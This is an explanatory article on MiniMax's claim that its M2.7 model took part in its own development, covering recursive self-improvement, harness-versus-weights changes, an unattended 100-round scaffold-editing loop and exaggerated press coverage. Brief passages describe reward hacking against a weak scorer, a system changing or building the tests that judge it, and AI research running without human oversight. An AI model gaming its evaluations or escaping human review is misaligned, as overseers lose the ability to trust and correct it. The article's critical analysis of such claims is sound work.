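# MiniMax M2.7's Self-Evolution Claim and the Automation of AI Research

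## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version is then better at making the next improvement. The idea was theoretical for decades, but it became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their models to help build new ones. In March 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax released a language model, M2.7, and said the model had been deeply involved in its own development, which it called "self-evolution". The significance of this claim depends on what changed and what that change made possible.

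### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and reach useful values through training.

Developers first collect web pages, books and computer code, and remove duplicates and junk. They then pretrain the model. It receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real continuation slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words is enough to make the model quite competent. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) attributes sophisticated capabilities to next-word prediction alone.

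A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then usually use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program. A scorer, in this case a set of software tests, grades each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scorer's quality matters because if the tests miss a certain kind of cheating, training will reinforce that too.

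Throughout, developers run candidate versions on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of tasks, and use the scores to choose between data mixtures, settings and checkpoints. Among fifty candidates, a few will score well by luck, so the winner's score on that set overstates its ability. Careful developers therefore keep a held-out test, made of tasks they did not use for any of these choices. They then deploy the model, releasing it to users, and its weights normally stay the same until the next version.

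Much of the work of developing AI systems is fairly ordinary engineering, such as writing data-cleaning scripts, finding out why a training run crashed, and comparing the logs of two experiments that should have agreed. AI systems now do a growing share of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The institute calls handing over research work in this way, in part or in full, AI R&D automation. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same development as one in which each generation of systems contributes to the next.

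### Weights and harness

A model's weights cannot open a file or run a test by themselves, so developers wrap the model in software called a harness, or scaffold, which supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another. A model that takes many steps toward a goal in this loop is called an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and divides Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

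The distinction matters because the harness and the weights change in very different ways. A harness is mostly readable text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness in minutes, and a person can inspect the edit and undo it. Changing the weights requires a training run, which costs far more, affects everything the model does, and produces numbers that nobody can simply read. Either kind of change can raise a score. If a coding agent keeps forgetting to run the tests before declaring a bug fixed, adding one line of instruction may help as much as a round of training. A system can therefore improve without any change to its model's weights.

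### What a system can change, from one answer to its successor

At the shallowest level, a system improves a single answer. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model drafts a reply, criticises it and revises it, and only the revised reply remains after the task ends. Early models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without an outside check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost all newer systems tie the criticism to an external signal, such as the result of running the code.

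The next level down is stored memory. An agent using Reflexion, another 2023 method, writes a note about what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The level below that is the rest of the harness. Agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code and keep the versions that test well.

A model can also, in effect, produce part of its own training data. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, software discards the reasoning that led to wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. A system can also contribute to the methods used to develop AI. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, has found some that have been used in the infrastructure for AI development.

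Training a model on data it made changes its weights, but a model can also influence its weights more directly. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), the model grades its own answers, and training adjusts the weights to favor the answers it graded highly. The deepest form of self-improvement is designing a successor, where an agent would choose the architecture, data and training plan of a new model and then train it. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, puts this at the far end of its scale of autonomy and calls it "closing the loop".

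A deeper change in this sense does not always last longer, and a model's update to its own weights can disappear sooner than an edit to its instruction file. Test-time training alters the weights while the model works on a particular query. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that those updates last for a session, whereas changes to a harness can accumulate indefinitely.

A system might also change the standard used to judge whether it has improved, and this is where self-improvement most easily goes wrong. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of change, a change of criterion. The scorer can fail even if nobody rewrites it. The paper cites a study in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20.

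### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined the idea more precisely. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized self-improvement mathematically in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, code and goal, and searches for a proof that some rewrite of its code would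 serve the goal better than continuing to search for an alternative. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, even if that replaces the part that searches for proofs. Nobody can produce such proofs for a modern language model. Present systems instead try a change and measure the result, so they are subject to all the weaknesses of the measurement.

### Two meanings of one term

Current writers use "recursive" to mean either that each improvement helps produce the next or that humans are no longer involved. Good didn't need to separate these meanings because his machine was better than people at everything, but they differ for systems that do only some of the work.

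Researchers mostly use the term to mean a feedback process in which a system's improvements help produce further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) describes the aim as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce later gains, and does not count repeated optimisation by itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets a somewhat weaker requirement, that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for further work and further improvement. Under that definition, the revised version need not be any better at making improvements.

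Governments and the press tend to use the other meaning. The AI Security Institute uses the term for the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention needed. Scribner (2026) describes it in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for the news site Axios, as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance".

Automation and recursion can each occur without the other. If people in a laboratory approve every experiment, but each new model speeds up work on the next one by more than the last model did, the process is a recursive loop with humans in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for this case, since it says the improving system can be a whole research arrangement of agents, people and computers, and need not be one program rewriting itself. By contrast, an unattended pipeline that trains a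 fresh model every month by the same fixed recipe on newer data is fully automated but not recursive. Each model may well beat its predecessor, but none of them improves the following month's work.

The feedback meaning is better for judging a particular system because it makes clear what one would have to observe. Full automation is also important, but it is a separate property, and calling it "full automation" avoids a lot of confusion.

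*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), a much-discussed Chinese proposal, ranks systems on five levels according to which decisions the AI controls. The 35 researchers behind it include some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) lists the levels and reports that the researchers sorted 491 papers into them.

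| Level | What the AI controls | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | 75.4% with Level 2 |
| 2 | Diagnosing its weaknesses and choosing the remedy | (see Level 1) |
| 3 | What it learns from next | 18.7% with Level 4 |
| 4 | How it adapts after deployment | (see Level 3) |
| 5 | The improvement process itself | 5.9% |

Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations and veto a release, so the highest level falls short of full automation. Reaching a given level also doesn't prove that a system has improved, since an AI could have complete control over its improvement process and make that process worse. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes "structural" from "effective" recursion, which is roughly the difference between a loop that can revise itself and a loop that gets better by doing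 so.

### Two questions to ask of any claim

Two tests cut through most of this vocabulary. Does the change persist? And is the changed system better at making further changes?

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent fixes 40 of 100 bugs it has never seen. It spends a night editing its own harness, then fixes 50 of another 100 equally hard bugs. If the edits are still in place a week later and still help with unfamiliar bugs, the improvement has persisted. If the agent had only spent longer on each bug, or learned the peculiarities of the bugs it practised on, little or no improvement would last.

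The second question needs a different experiment, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. The old version of the agent spends a night improving one copy of the original, which scores 40, and the new version spends a night improving another copy with the same computing budget. If both copies end up at 50, the new version is better at fixing bugs but no better at improving agents. If the new version's copy instead reaches 56, the first night's improvement has increased the second's. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also takes the defining question to be whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about.

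The second experiment is needed because a better coder is not necessarily a better improver. Improving a coding agent is largely a matter of coding, so one may often lead to the other, which is Good's reasoning on a small scale. But that has to be tested. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point to work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's own benchmark score diverged from the performance of the descendants it produced. They also note that a loop whose improver never changes can yield gains that accumulate over many rounds and recur when somebody reruns the whole loop. Many useful systems work this way. A rising curve over many rounds therefore answers the first question at best.

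There is little evidence on whether AI systems can become better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and 26 claimed a better improver. Only 4 of those 26 compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget. Even if the later improver did better, one such comparison would not show that its advantage grows from round to round, as an intelligence explosion requires. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, have improved how they produce later ones, but that the survey's evidence does not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

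## What did MiniMax say M2.7 did in its own development?

MiniMax (2026) announced M2.7 on 18 March 2026 in *MiniMax M2.7: Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, calling it "our first model deeply participating in its ...". The description rests on two pieces of work. An agent running on M2.7 did much of the routine work of the company's reinforcement learning team, and M2.7 also improved a coding agent's harness over more than 100 unattended rounds. In May, MiniMax added some detail in a technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The two documents describe fairly clearly what the model did, but give little indication of how much it contributed to the finished product.

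### The company and the release

MiniMax was founded in early 2022 and develops its own models and apps. It had more than 300 million individual users by July 2026, according to IT之家's *消息称稀宇科技MiniMax计划推出参数规模2.7万亿新一代大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on its plans for a much larger model. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and rose nearly 24 percent in a single day nine days before the M2.7 launch, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026).

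M2.7 came five weeks after its predecessor, M2.5. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains 256 small sub-networks and a routing step picks eight of them for each piece of text. M2.7 has about 230 billion weights but uses only about 10 billion for any one prediction, so it takes little compute to run for its size. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a technical profile of the two models, the architecture settings in their configuration files are identical. M2.7's contribution to its own development therefore did not include redesigning the network.

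MiniMax had usually published its models' weights, but at first it offered M2.7 only through its own agent product and its paid programming interface. VentureBeat, a technology news site, counted MiniMax as the second Chinese startup in recent months, after z.ai, to keep a leading model proprietary. The weights soon appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on 11 April 2026 according to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7*, a reference page for developers.

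M2.7's licence (MiniMax, 2026) lets individuals, universities and non-profit organisations use and modify the model free of charge for non-commercial purposes, requires written permission for any commercial use, and forbids military use. NVIDIA labels the licence "Modified MIT", which was the licence for M2.5, but the text that accompanies M2.7 is headed "Non-Commercial License" and is stricter than that label suggests. Anyone can run M2.7 with the released weights, but they can't use them to examine the self-evolution work, which took place in MiniMax's own harnesses and on its own evaluation sets.

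### How a model can help to make itself

A model can help develop itself because training produces usable checkpoints before the final release, and an early checkpoint can work on the experiments that shape a later one. MiniMax credits "an internal version of M2.7" with building the research harness, but does not identify the checkpoint or say how far its abilities fell short of the released model's.

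MiniMax says that during development, the model updated its own memory and built "dozens of complex skills" to help with reinforcement learning experiments. A skill here is a written procedure that an agent can look up when needed, such as how to launch a training run on the company's computers. In one of MiniMax's tests, each skill was more than 2,000 tokens long, or about three pages of text.

MiniMax then had the model improve "its learning process and harness" based on the experiments' results, and the company credits this step with starting a cycle of self-evolution. The reference to the harness is clear enough, but MiniMax does not define "learning process", which could mean anything from the agent's notes on past experiments to the recipe for training the weights.

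### The research harness

MiniMax's departments have very different working environments, so an agent that does well in one may do poorly in another. The company therefore assigned the internal version of M2.7 to build a harness that could work with several research groups. The harness covers data pipelines, training environments, computing infrastructure and collaboration between teams, and it keeps its memory between sessions.

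*The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls this arrangement the Model Iteration System and describes its principle as "humans steer while models build". Researchers set the goals, direct the agent by chat and review what it produces. The harness also includes safety guardrails and tools for running evaluations, and MiniMax says it contains "zero human-written code". However, an engineer can shape a program considerably without writing any of it, by specifying what it must do and rejecting drafts. MiniMax does not describe how much direction of this kind M2.7 received.

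MiniMax's main example is the daily work of its reinforcement learning team, which involves a lot of monitoring. When M2-series models practise on tasks, one attempt can last from seconds to hours and include thousands of actions. The team also changes the mix of subjects and the length and difficulty of the tasks between training stages. If a score stops rising, the cause may be a bad idea, a broken tool or a faulty scorer, and somebody has to read the logs to find out which.

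MiniMax rewards the model for finishing quickly. Suppose a researcher suspects that this leads it to skip checks. In the routine MiniMax describes, the researcher would first discuss the idea with the agent, which helps review the literature. The agent keeps track of the experiment's specification (the agreed list of what to run and compare), prepares the data and other files, and launches the runs.

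The agent monitors experiments while they run. If a measurement looks wrong, it reads the logs, looks for the fault and corrects the code. It then files a merge request, which is a proposal to add the correction to the team's shared code, and runs a smoke test, which is a quick check that the program starts and performs its basic functions. MiniMax says that the agent also identifies and makes "subtle yet key changes", and that this work might once have required several researchers from different teams. People now join for critical decisions and discussions. The company estimates that M2.7 can handle 30 to 50 percent of the workflow.

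*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the same division of labour as two loops, with people planning an experiment and the agent carrying it out. Major decisions about what to do next require human review, but between reviews the agent may continue with "bounded analysis" by itself. So it can decide which log to open or which setting to correct, while the researchers decide whether the line of research is worth continuing. In MiniMax's example, the researcher also provides the original idea.

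The agent also adjusts the configuration of training runs, and according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* it "directly intervenes in its training loop". Changing a run's settings changes the weights it produces, so if any of those runs fed into the released model, earlier versions of M2.7 had some influence on its weights, through a process that people had designed and were supervising.

### The loop of more than 100 rounds

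MiniMax also wanted the agent to improve the harness itself. According to the announcement, the harness collects feedback, builds evaluation sets for internal tasks, and uses them to revise its own structure, skills, memory and connections to outside tools. In the company's example, M2.7 had to improve a model's programming performance on an internal scaffold.

M2.7 worked on this "entirely autonomously", repeating six steps for more than 100 rounds:

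1. Analyse the records of failed attempts.
2. Plan changes.
3. Edit the scaffold's code.
4. Run the evaluations.
5. Compare the results.
6. Keep the changes or revert them.

For example, if the records showed that the coding agent was not running its tests, M2.7 might add a reminder to the scaffold and keep it only if the agent's score then rose. This is trial and error, with a language model suggesting what to try. Its suggestions have an advantage over random changes because they start from an actual failure.

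MiniMax names three kinds of improvement that M2.7 found. The first was a better combination of sampling parameters, the settings that govern how a harness picks each next token (piece of text) from the probabilities that the model returns. The best known is temperature. If a model gives one token a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 69 and 31 percent, and 2 changes them to about 55 and 45 percent. M2.7 also tuned the frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely each time it recurs, and the presence penalty, which makes it less likely by a fixed amount once it has appeared.

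These settings can matter a good deal for code, where a penalty on repetition can do harm because the same variable name has to recur many times. But conventional software has searched for good combinations of three numbers for decades. MiniMax recommends a temperature of 1.0 on the page where it publishes the weights, and does not mention whether the loop produced that value.

M2.7 also wrote more specific workflow guidelines for the coding agent. One was to search other files for the same bug pattern after fixing it in one place. This is the sort of advice a senior programmer gives a junior one, and it could plausibly help with many tasks. MiniMax has since cut the example from the post.

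The remaining example is loop detection. Agents sometimes repeat the same failing command until they run out of time. A scaffold can detect repeated actions and interrupt them, for instance by prompting the model to try another approach. MiniMax does not describe the version that M2.7 added.

All of these changes are to the software and settings around a model, not to its weights. MiniMax reports that, together with the loop's other optimisations, they improved performance on internal evaluation sets by 30 percent. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* classes the episode as "recursive scaffold upgrades" because the model was improving infrastructure that would shape its later versions.

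### The forecast of full autonomy

In the announcement, MiniMax says it expects self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy, with AI systems coordinating data construction, model training, inference architecture (the machinery for running a trained model), evaluation and other stages "without human involvement". It gives no date. This would be full automation in the sense used by the AI Security Institute, whereas in the reinforcement learning team's routine, people supply the ideas and make the important decisions. As a preliminary test of how far the model could get alone, MiniMax entered M2.7 in 22 small machine learning competitions, where it won a medal about two times in three.

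Data construction may already be the most automated stage on MiniMax's list, although the company does not present it as self-evolution. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes, for example, how agents turn old Stack Overflow questions into practice tasks for the model. An agent writes one script that sets up a suitable computing environment and another that tests whether somebody has solved the task. If the test doesn't work, the agent receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Other agents launch applications that a model has written, click through them and reject those that don't work.

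People still play an important part in these pipelines. For the application tasks, MiniMax's engineers wrote the templates that a model used to generate requests, the instructions on good design and the grading criteria. For instance, they noticed that early models overused gradient backgrounds and told the model to stop. MiniMax also does not say that M2.7 powered the agents in these pipelines. For several kinds of office and research work, the training examples came from "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which it does not name. If some of those teachers were other companies' models, that part of the process would be AI helping to build AI, but not M2.7 helping to build itself.

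### The details MiniMax left out

The figure of 30 to 50 percent has no stated unit, and accounts differ on its scope. CnTechPost took it from a company statement on launch day. A Chinese-language article from the same day, lmlearning.cn's *MiniMax M2.7 发布*, applies it much more widely.

| Account | What M2.7 handles 30 to 50 percent of |
|---|---|
| MiniMax, March | "The workflow", in a passage on the reinforcement learning team |
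| CnTechPost, March | The workload "in certain research and development scenarios" |
| lmlearning.cn, March | The workload of the entire research and development workflow |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, May | "The daily iteration workload" |

The narrow reading is safer. Both of MiniMax's own documents give the figure at the end of a description of one team's experiments, and neither extends it to pretraining, data collection or the company as a whole. The wording also changed slightly, from M2.7 being "capable of handling" this share of the work in March to "absorbing" it in May. The earlier wording could be an estimate of what the model could do if researchers let it, while the later wording sounds like a description of what it was already doing.

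Even for one team, a percentage of a workflow depends on what is counted. If the agent carries out four of an experiment's ten steps, MiniMax could fairly call that 40 percent, but those four steps might have taken up a tenth of a researcher's hours or most of them. The agent's share could also grow without reducing anyone's work. If experiments become easy to launch and the agent launches twice as many, it also has more logs to read, so it does a larger share of a larger total.

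MiniMax also gives neither the starting score nor the final one for the 30 percent gain. If the agent started at 40 out of 100, a relative gain of 30 percent would bring it to 52, and a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 70. The company does not describe the tasks in the evaluation sets or say how many there were or how many times it ran them. It is also unclear who made the sets. MiniMax says its harness builds evaluation sets for internal tasks, so M2.7 may have helped make the tests that measured its success, or people may have written them all beforehand. On the Hugging Face page, MiniMax drops the qualification and reports only "a 30% performance improvement".

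It is unclear which model improved. In its announcement, MiniMax said M2.7 optimised "a model's programming performance", which could refer to M2.7 itself, M2.5 or a smaller model. The later documents describe only M2.7 optimising a programming scaffold. If M2.7 ran in that scaffold, this was a kind of self-improvement, but if the scaffold was for a weaker model, M2.7 was doing useful engineering on another system.

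MiniMax mentions no held-out test for the loop. This is a serious omission, because M2.7 used evaluation results more than 100 times to decide which changes to keep. In the machine learning competitions, by contrast, MiniMax chose among M2.7's entries by their results on validation data and reported the medal rate on separate test data. The company also knows that familiar benchmarks can mislead. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, a more efficient network design for an earlier model appeared to match the standard one on four well-known benchmarks, and showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning only at a larger scale.

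MiniMax also gives no hours, chips or token counts for the loop, although each of the 100 rounds involved running a coding agent through a set of tasks. For the competitions, it specifies a single Nvidia A30, a fairly modest chip, and 24 hours per trial. Without similar figures for the loop, nobody can estimate its cost or compare M2.7's search with what an engineer, or a simple program that tried settings at random, would have found for the same money.

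The largest gap in MiniMax's account is how much the released model owed to self-evolution. To find out, MiniMax would have needed an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the loss. It ran such experiments on other parts of the M2 design. In one, small test models scored 24.1 on a mathematics benchmark with a finer division into experts and 19.6 without it. MiniMax reports nothing comparable for the research harness or the loop. A full ablation would be expensive, since it would mean developing a second M2.7 without the agent's help, but the company could have listed which of the agent's changes went into the final training run.

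*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives two general explanations for the models' gains. In the introduction, MiniMax writes that the gains from M2 to M2.7 already reflect self-evolution. In the discussion of results, it says that the size of the gains follows its investments in data. The score on NL2Repo, a test of building a whole code repository from a description, rose from 26.6 for M2.5 to 39.8 for M2.7, which MiniMax credits to new training data.

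The coding loop, at least, cannot have raised that score directly, because MiniMax ran NL2Repo and three other coding benchmarks with M2.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than in the scaffold M2.7 had spent 100 rounds improving. The better scaffold might still have helped indirectly by producing better attempts for the model to learn from, but MiniMax does not report using it for that.

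## How did journalists and analysts read the claim in March 2026?

Technology sites, newsletters and a Hong Kong stockbroker wrote about M2.7 within a few days of its launch, relying mostly on MiniMax's own account. They repeated the same figures but disagreed about what the figures measured. Some wrote that the model had trained itself, a much larger claim than MiniMax made in its English announcement, although the company may have encouraged that reading elsewhere.

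### The first reports

VentureBeat published a long report on launch day that called MiniMax's work a "move toward recursive self-improvement" and predicted that models would shape their own progress as much as human researchers do. It also suggested that companies adopting models that can improve their own harnesses may pull ahead of those that rely on people to make the improvements.

That lesson doesn't follow directly from what MiniMax did. The company's 30 percent gain came from its own scaffold and was measured on its own evaluation sets. Customers of M2.7 get a model whose weights stay fixed. To repeat the exercise, they would need a harness that the model can edit, a good set of tests for their own work, and the money to run those tests a hundred times. That may well be worth doing, but customers would have to set it up themselves. Van Weelie (2026), in *MiniMax releases M2.7*, a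 news item for the AI firm DataNorth, blurred this point by crediting the model with a "native self-evolution mechanism", which sounds like a product feature.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* was more careful, as the "reportedly" suggests. It noted that OpenAI had recently made a similar claim for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It also compared M2.7 with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar research system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The comparison fits the 100-round loop well, since that loop also kept or dropped code edits according to test results.

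The Decoder warned that benchmark scores are only rough guides because they depend on prompt wording and test conditions. It applied this warning to the published scores but repeated MiniMax's figure of 30 to 50 percent without comment. That figure raises a different doubt, because MiniMax never explained what it had counted.

Some coverage emphasized other aspects of M2.7 over self-evolution. AINews, a daily newsletter from the publication Latent Space, led with the price and wrote that "the story is efficiency here", because M2.7 matched the Chinese model GLM-5 at about a third of the cost. It quoted MiniMax's slogan and drew a connection to Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but added that MiniMax "only" claimed 30 to 50 percent of the workflow. *MiniMax's M2.7 model competes with Gemini and Opus*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter Data Points, mentioned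 the closed weights and benchmark scores in the item's headline.

The Hong Kong broker uSMART reported in *MiniMax Unveils M2.7 Large Model, AI "Self-Evolution" Sparks Capital Market Attention* that MiniMax's shares rose more than 22 percent at one point on launch day, to about HK$1,270. It attributed the rise to the announcement and argued that a model that helps optimise itself could cut development costs. It also said that some unnamed institutions had cautioned that the evidence came mainly from internal tests and specific scenarios.

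The share price is weak evidence of what investors thought about self-evolution. The shares had jumped by a similar amount nine days earlier, which CnTechPost attributed to heavy use of MiniMax's models in OpenClaw, a popular agent. MiniMax also advertised M2.7 as much better than M2.5 in OpenClaw, so investors had an ordinary commercial reason to buy.

### How a share of one team's work became a model that trained itself

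Smaller outlets used the boldest wording. AI Productivity's *Minimax M2.7 Trained Itself on 30-50% of Its Own RL Workflow* is undated, but it describes the release of the weights as still to come, which places it before 11 April. Coding Beauty's *Is this it?*, an undated newsletter, asked whether M2.7 was how the "singularity", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control, would happen. Larger outlets also changed the claim's wording, but more mildly.

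| Account | Wording | What it implies beyond MiniMax's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | M2.7 "handled" 30 to 50 percent of "its own development workflow" | The share covers the making of the whole model |
| Data Points | M2.7 "autonomously handled" 30 to 50 percent of its reinforcement learning workflow | Nobody steered or reviewed that share of the work |
| The Decoder | M2.7 "improved its own training process" through autonomous loops | The unattended loop changed how MiniMax trained the weights |
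| AI Productivity | M2.7 "trained itself" | The model did the training, and not just some of the work around it |
| uSMART | Performance rose about 30 percent "compared with the previous generation" | The figure compares M2.7 with M2.5 |
| Coding Beauty | M2.7 "refines its own architecture" | The model redesigned its own neural network |

VentureBeat's seemingly small change makes the claim much larger. MiniMax wrote only of "the workflow" in its reinforcement learning team's experiments, which are one part of developing a model. If those experiments made up a fifth of all the work, M2.7's share of the whole would be between 6 and 10 percent, but a reader of VentureBeat could fairly conclude that it was up to half.

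Data Points cited VentureBeat as its source. It restored the reference to reinforcement learning, but listed the 100 rounds of coding improvements as one of the ways M2.7 had handled its 30 to 50 percent share of the research. In MiniMax's account these were separate pieces of work, and only the coding loop ran without people. Merging the two makes it seem that the research also ran without people.

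AI Productivity confused the scaffold with the training setup. It wrote that the model modified "its own training setup" over more than 100 rounds, where MiniMax had written "scaffold code". A scaffold edit takes effect as soon as someone restarts the agent, but a change to the training setup can be evaluated only after another training run. A hundred rounds would therefore have required a hundred training runs, even if small ones, making the experiment far more expensive and more striking.

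The article also said that the benchmarks "back up that something changed", because M2.7 scored higher than M2.5. New versions of a model usually score higher than old ones, and MiniMax credited one of the larger gains to new training data, so the higher scores alone don't show that self-evolution caused the improvement. uSMART also confused improvement between versions with the effect of self-evolution, since MiniMax reported the 30 percent gain for its loop, not for M2.7 over M2.5.

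Coding Beauty probably based its claim about architecture on a misread pronoun. MiniMax wrote that its internal harness "continuously iterates its own architecture", along with its skills and memory, where "its own" refers to the harness. The neural network's design did not change between M2.5 and M2.7. Coding Beauty also wrote that a "recursive self-critique loop" had replaced human labelling and reduced the model's hallucinations, or made-up answers. MiniMax's announcement mentions self-criticism only in the harness for the machine learning competitions and doesn't discuss hallucinations.

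Journalists took the word "training" from MiniMax, however. CnTechPost, citing a company statement, wrote on launch day that M2.7 could take a deep part in "its own training and iterative optimization processes". The Chinese-language site lmlearning.cn attributed to the company the claim that M2.7 was the first model to participate deeply in iterating its own training process, and uSMART used nearly the same words. The three accounts appeared on the same day with such similar phrasing that they may well go back to one Chinese statement. If so, MiniMax made a stronger claim to its home audience than the "own evolution" of its English post.

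The stronger version has some basis. In the reinforcement learning team's routine, the agent launched training runs and corrected their code, so "took part in its own training" is a fair description. "Trained itself" is misleading because it leaves out the researchers who chose the experiments and judged the results. The lmlearning.cn headline, which translates roughly as "the model begins helping to train itself", is better than several of the English ones.

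### The restrained readings

i-SCOOP's *MiniMax M2.7 improves itself*, an undated explainer that describes the model as still proprietary, made the most useful distinction. It told readers that the news was "system level self revision" and not autonomous retraining, and that people still set the goals, provided the infrastructure and decided what counted as success. Daily Dose of Data Science's *MiniMax M2.7: The self-refactoring Agent architecture*, also undated, likewise noted that the 30 percent gain came "without any retraining".

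They are right about the loop. As a result, someone who runs M2.7 in a different harness gets none of the gain unless they copy the changes across and those changes suit the new software.

But "only the harness" leaves out part of the announcement. The agent that worked for the reinforcement learning team also adjusted training runs, so it may have influenced the released model's weights. This work is closer to what people usually mean by AI building AI, and a sceptic who understands the loop correctly can still underrate it.

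Huge Magazine's *MiniMax Built a Model That Helped Train Itself* (2026) was undecided, and its full headline called the result "Either the Future or a Very Good Story". The magazine said that a model's participation in its own evolution could mean anything from something philosophically interesting to "mostly marketing", and it wanted someone other than MiniMax to replicate the claim. Even so, it reported that M2.7 had helped generate its own training data, which MiniMax did not state in its announcement.

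The magazine also wanted to see independent scores within 90 days on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. AINews reported a similar request from Reddit users, who were wary of models that do well on benchmarks and then struggle with unfamiliar tasks. Those tests are worth having, but they would only show whether M2.7 is a good model. A team working without AI help could have built a model with the same scores, so checking the self-evolution claim requires evidence about the development process.

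### The enthusiasts' case

Mindplex's *New model demonstrates practical steps toward AI self-evolution* (2026), published on 27 March, ended by quoting the YouTuber Matthew Berman: "Hard Takeoff has started". A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, so fast that people have little time to react. The article did not give Berman's reasons.

Natural 20's *it evolved 100+ times with zero human input*, by the newsletter writer Wes Roth, makes a better argument. Roth put most weight on the loop: "Over 100 rounds. Zero humans." He considered MiniMax's account more concrete than anything the major Western laboratories had published on self-improvement, and asked what the next model, M3, would look like if M2.7 helped to build it.

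The argument is stronger when combined with a point many engineers were making that week. AINews found that the most common theme in its roundup of posts about agents was that the harness was becoming "the real differentiator". The engineers thought a coding agent's success depends heavily on its tools, how easily it can read the codebase, and the feedback it gets when something fails. i-SCOOP agreed that much of the recent gain in advanced systems comes from better scaffolding.

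If that is right, the sceptics' remark that M2.7 changed only its harness is a much weaker objection, because a good deal of progress now comes from changes to the harness. The harness is also the part a model can change most easily. Since nobody had to attend the 100 rounds, a company could run a thousand by buying more computing time, without hiring anyone. The better harness could then help the people and agents who build the next model.

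The first half of this argument seems right, but the second half relies too much on "zero humans". No person intervened during the rounds, but MiniMax's staff gave M2.7 the job, and the company has not said who wrote the tests used to decide which edits to keep. Roth also called the loop a "controlled experiment", although MiniMax reports no comparison with any other method. He wrote that the research agent handled "end to end" everything a team of engineers used to do, then immediately put its share of the work at 30 to 50 percent.

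A hard takeoff would also require continued gains, and MiniMax published only a total. Steady improvement of about 0.26 percent a round would compound to 30 percent after 100 rounds and 69 percent after 200. If most of the gain instead came from the first ten rounds, when M2.7 fixed the obvious faults, another 100 rounds might add almost nothing. Both patterns fit the published figure, though people who tune software professionally would probably expect the second.

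### Commentary after March

Later writers kept using the early wording, though they had more time and in some cases more documents. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*, a business analysis from April, repeated that M2.7 had modified "its training infrastructure" over 100 rounds. It also sensibly clarified that the 30 to 50 percent referred to operational tasks such as monitoring pipelines, and did not mean the model had done half of its own fundamental research.

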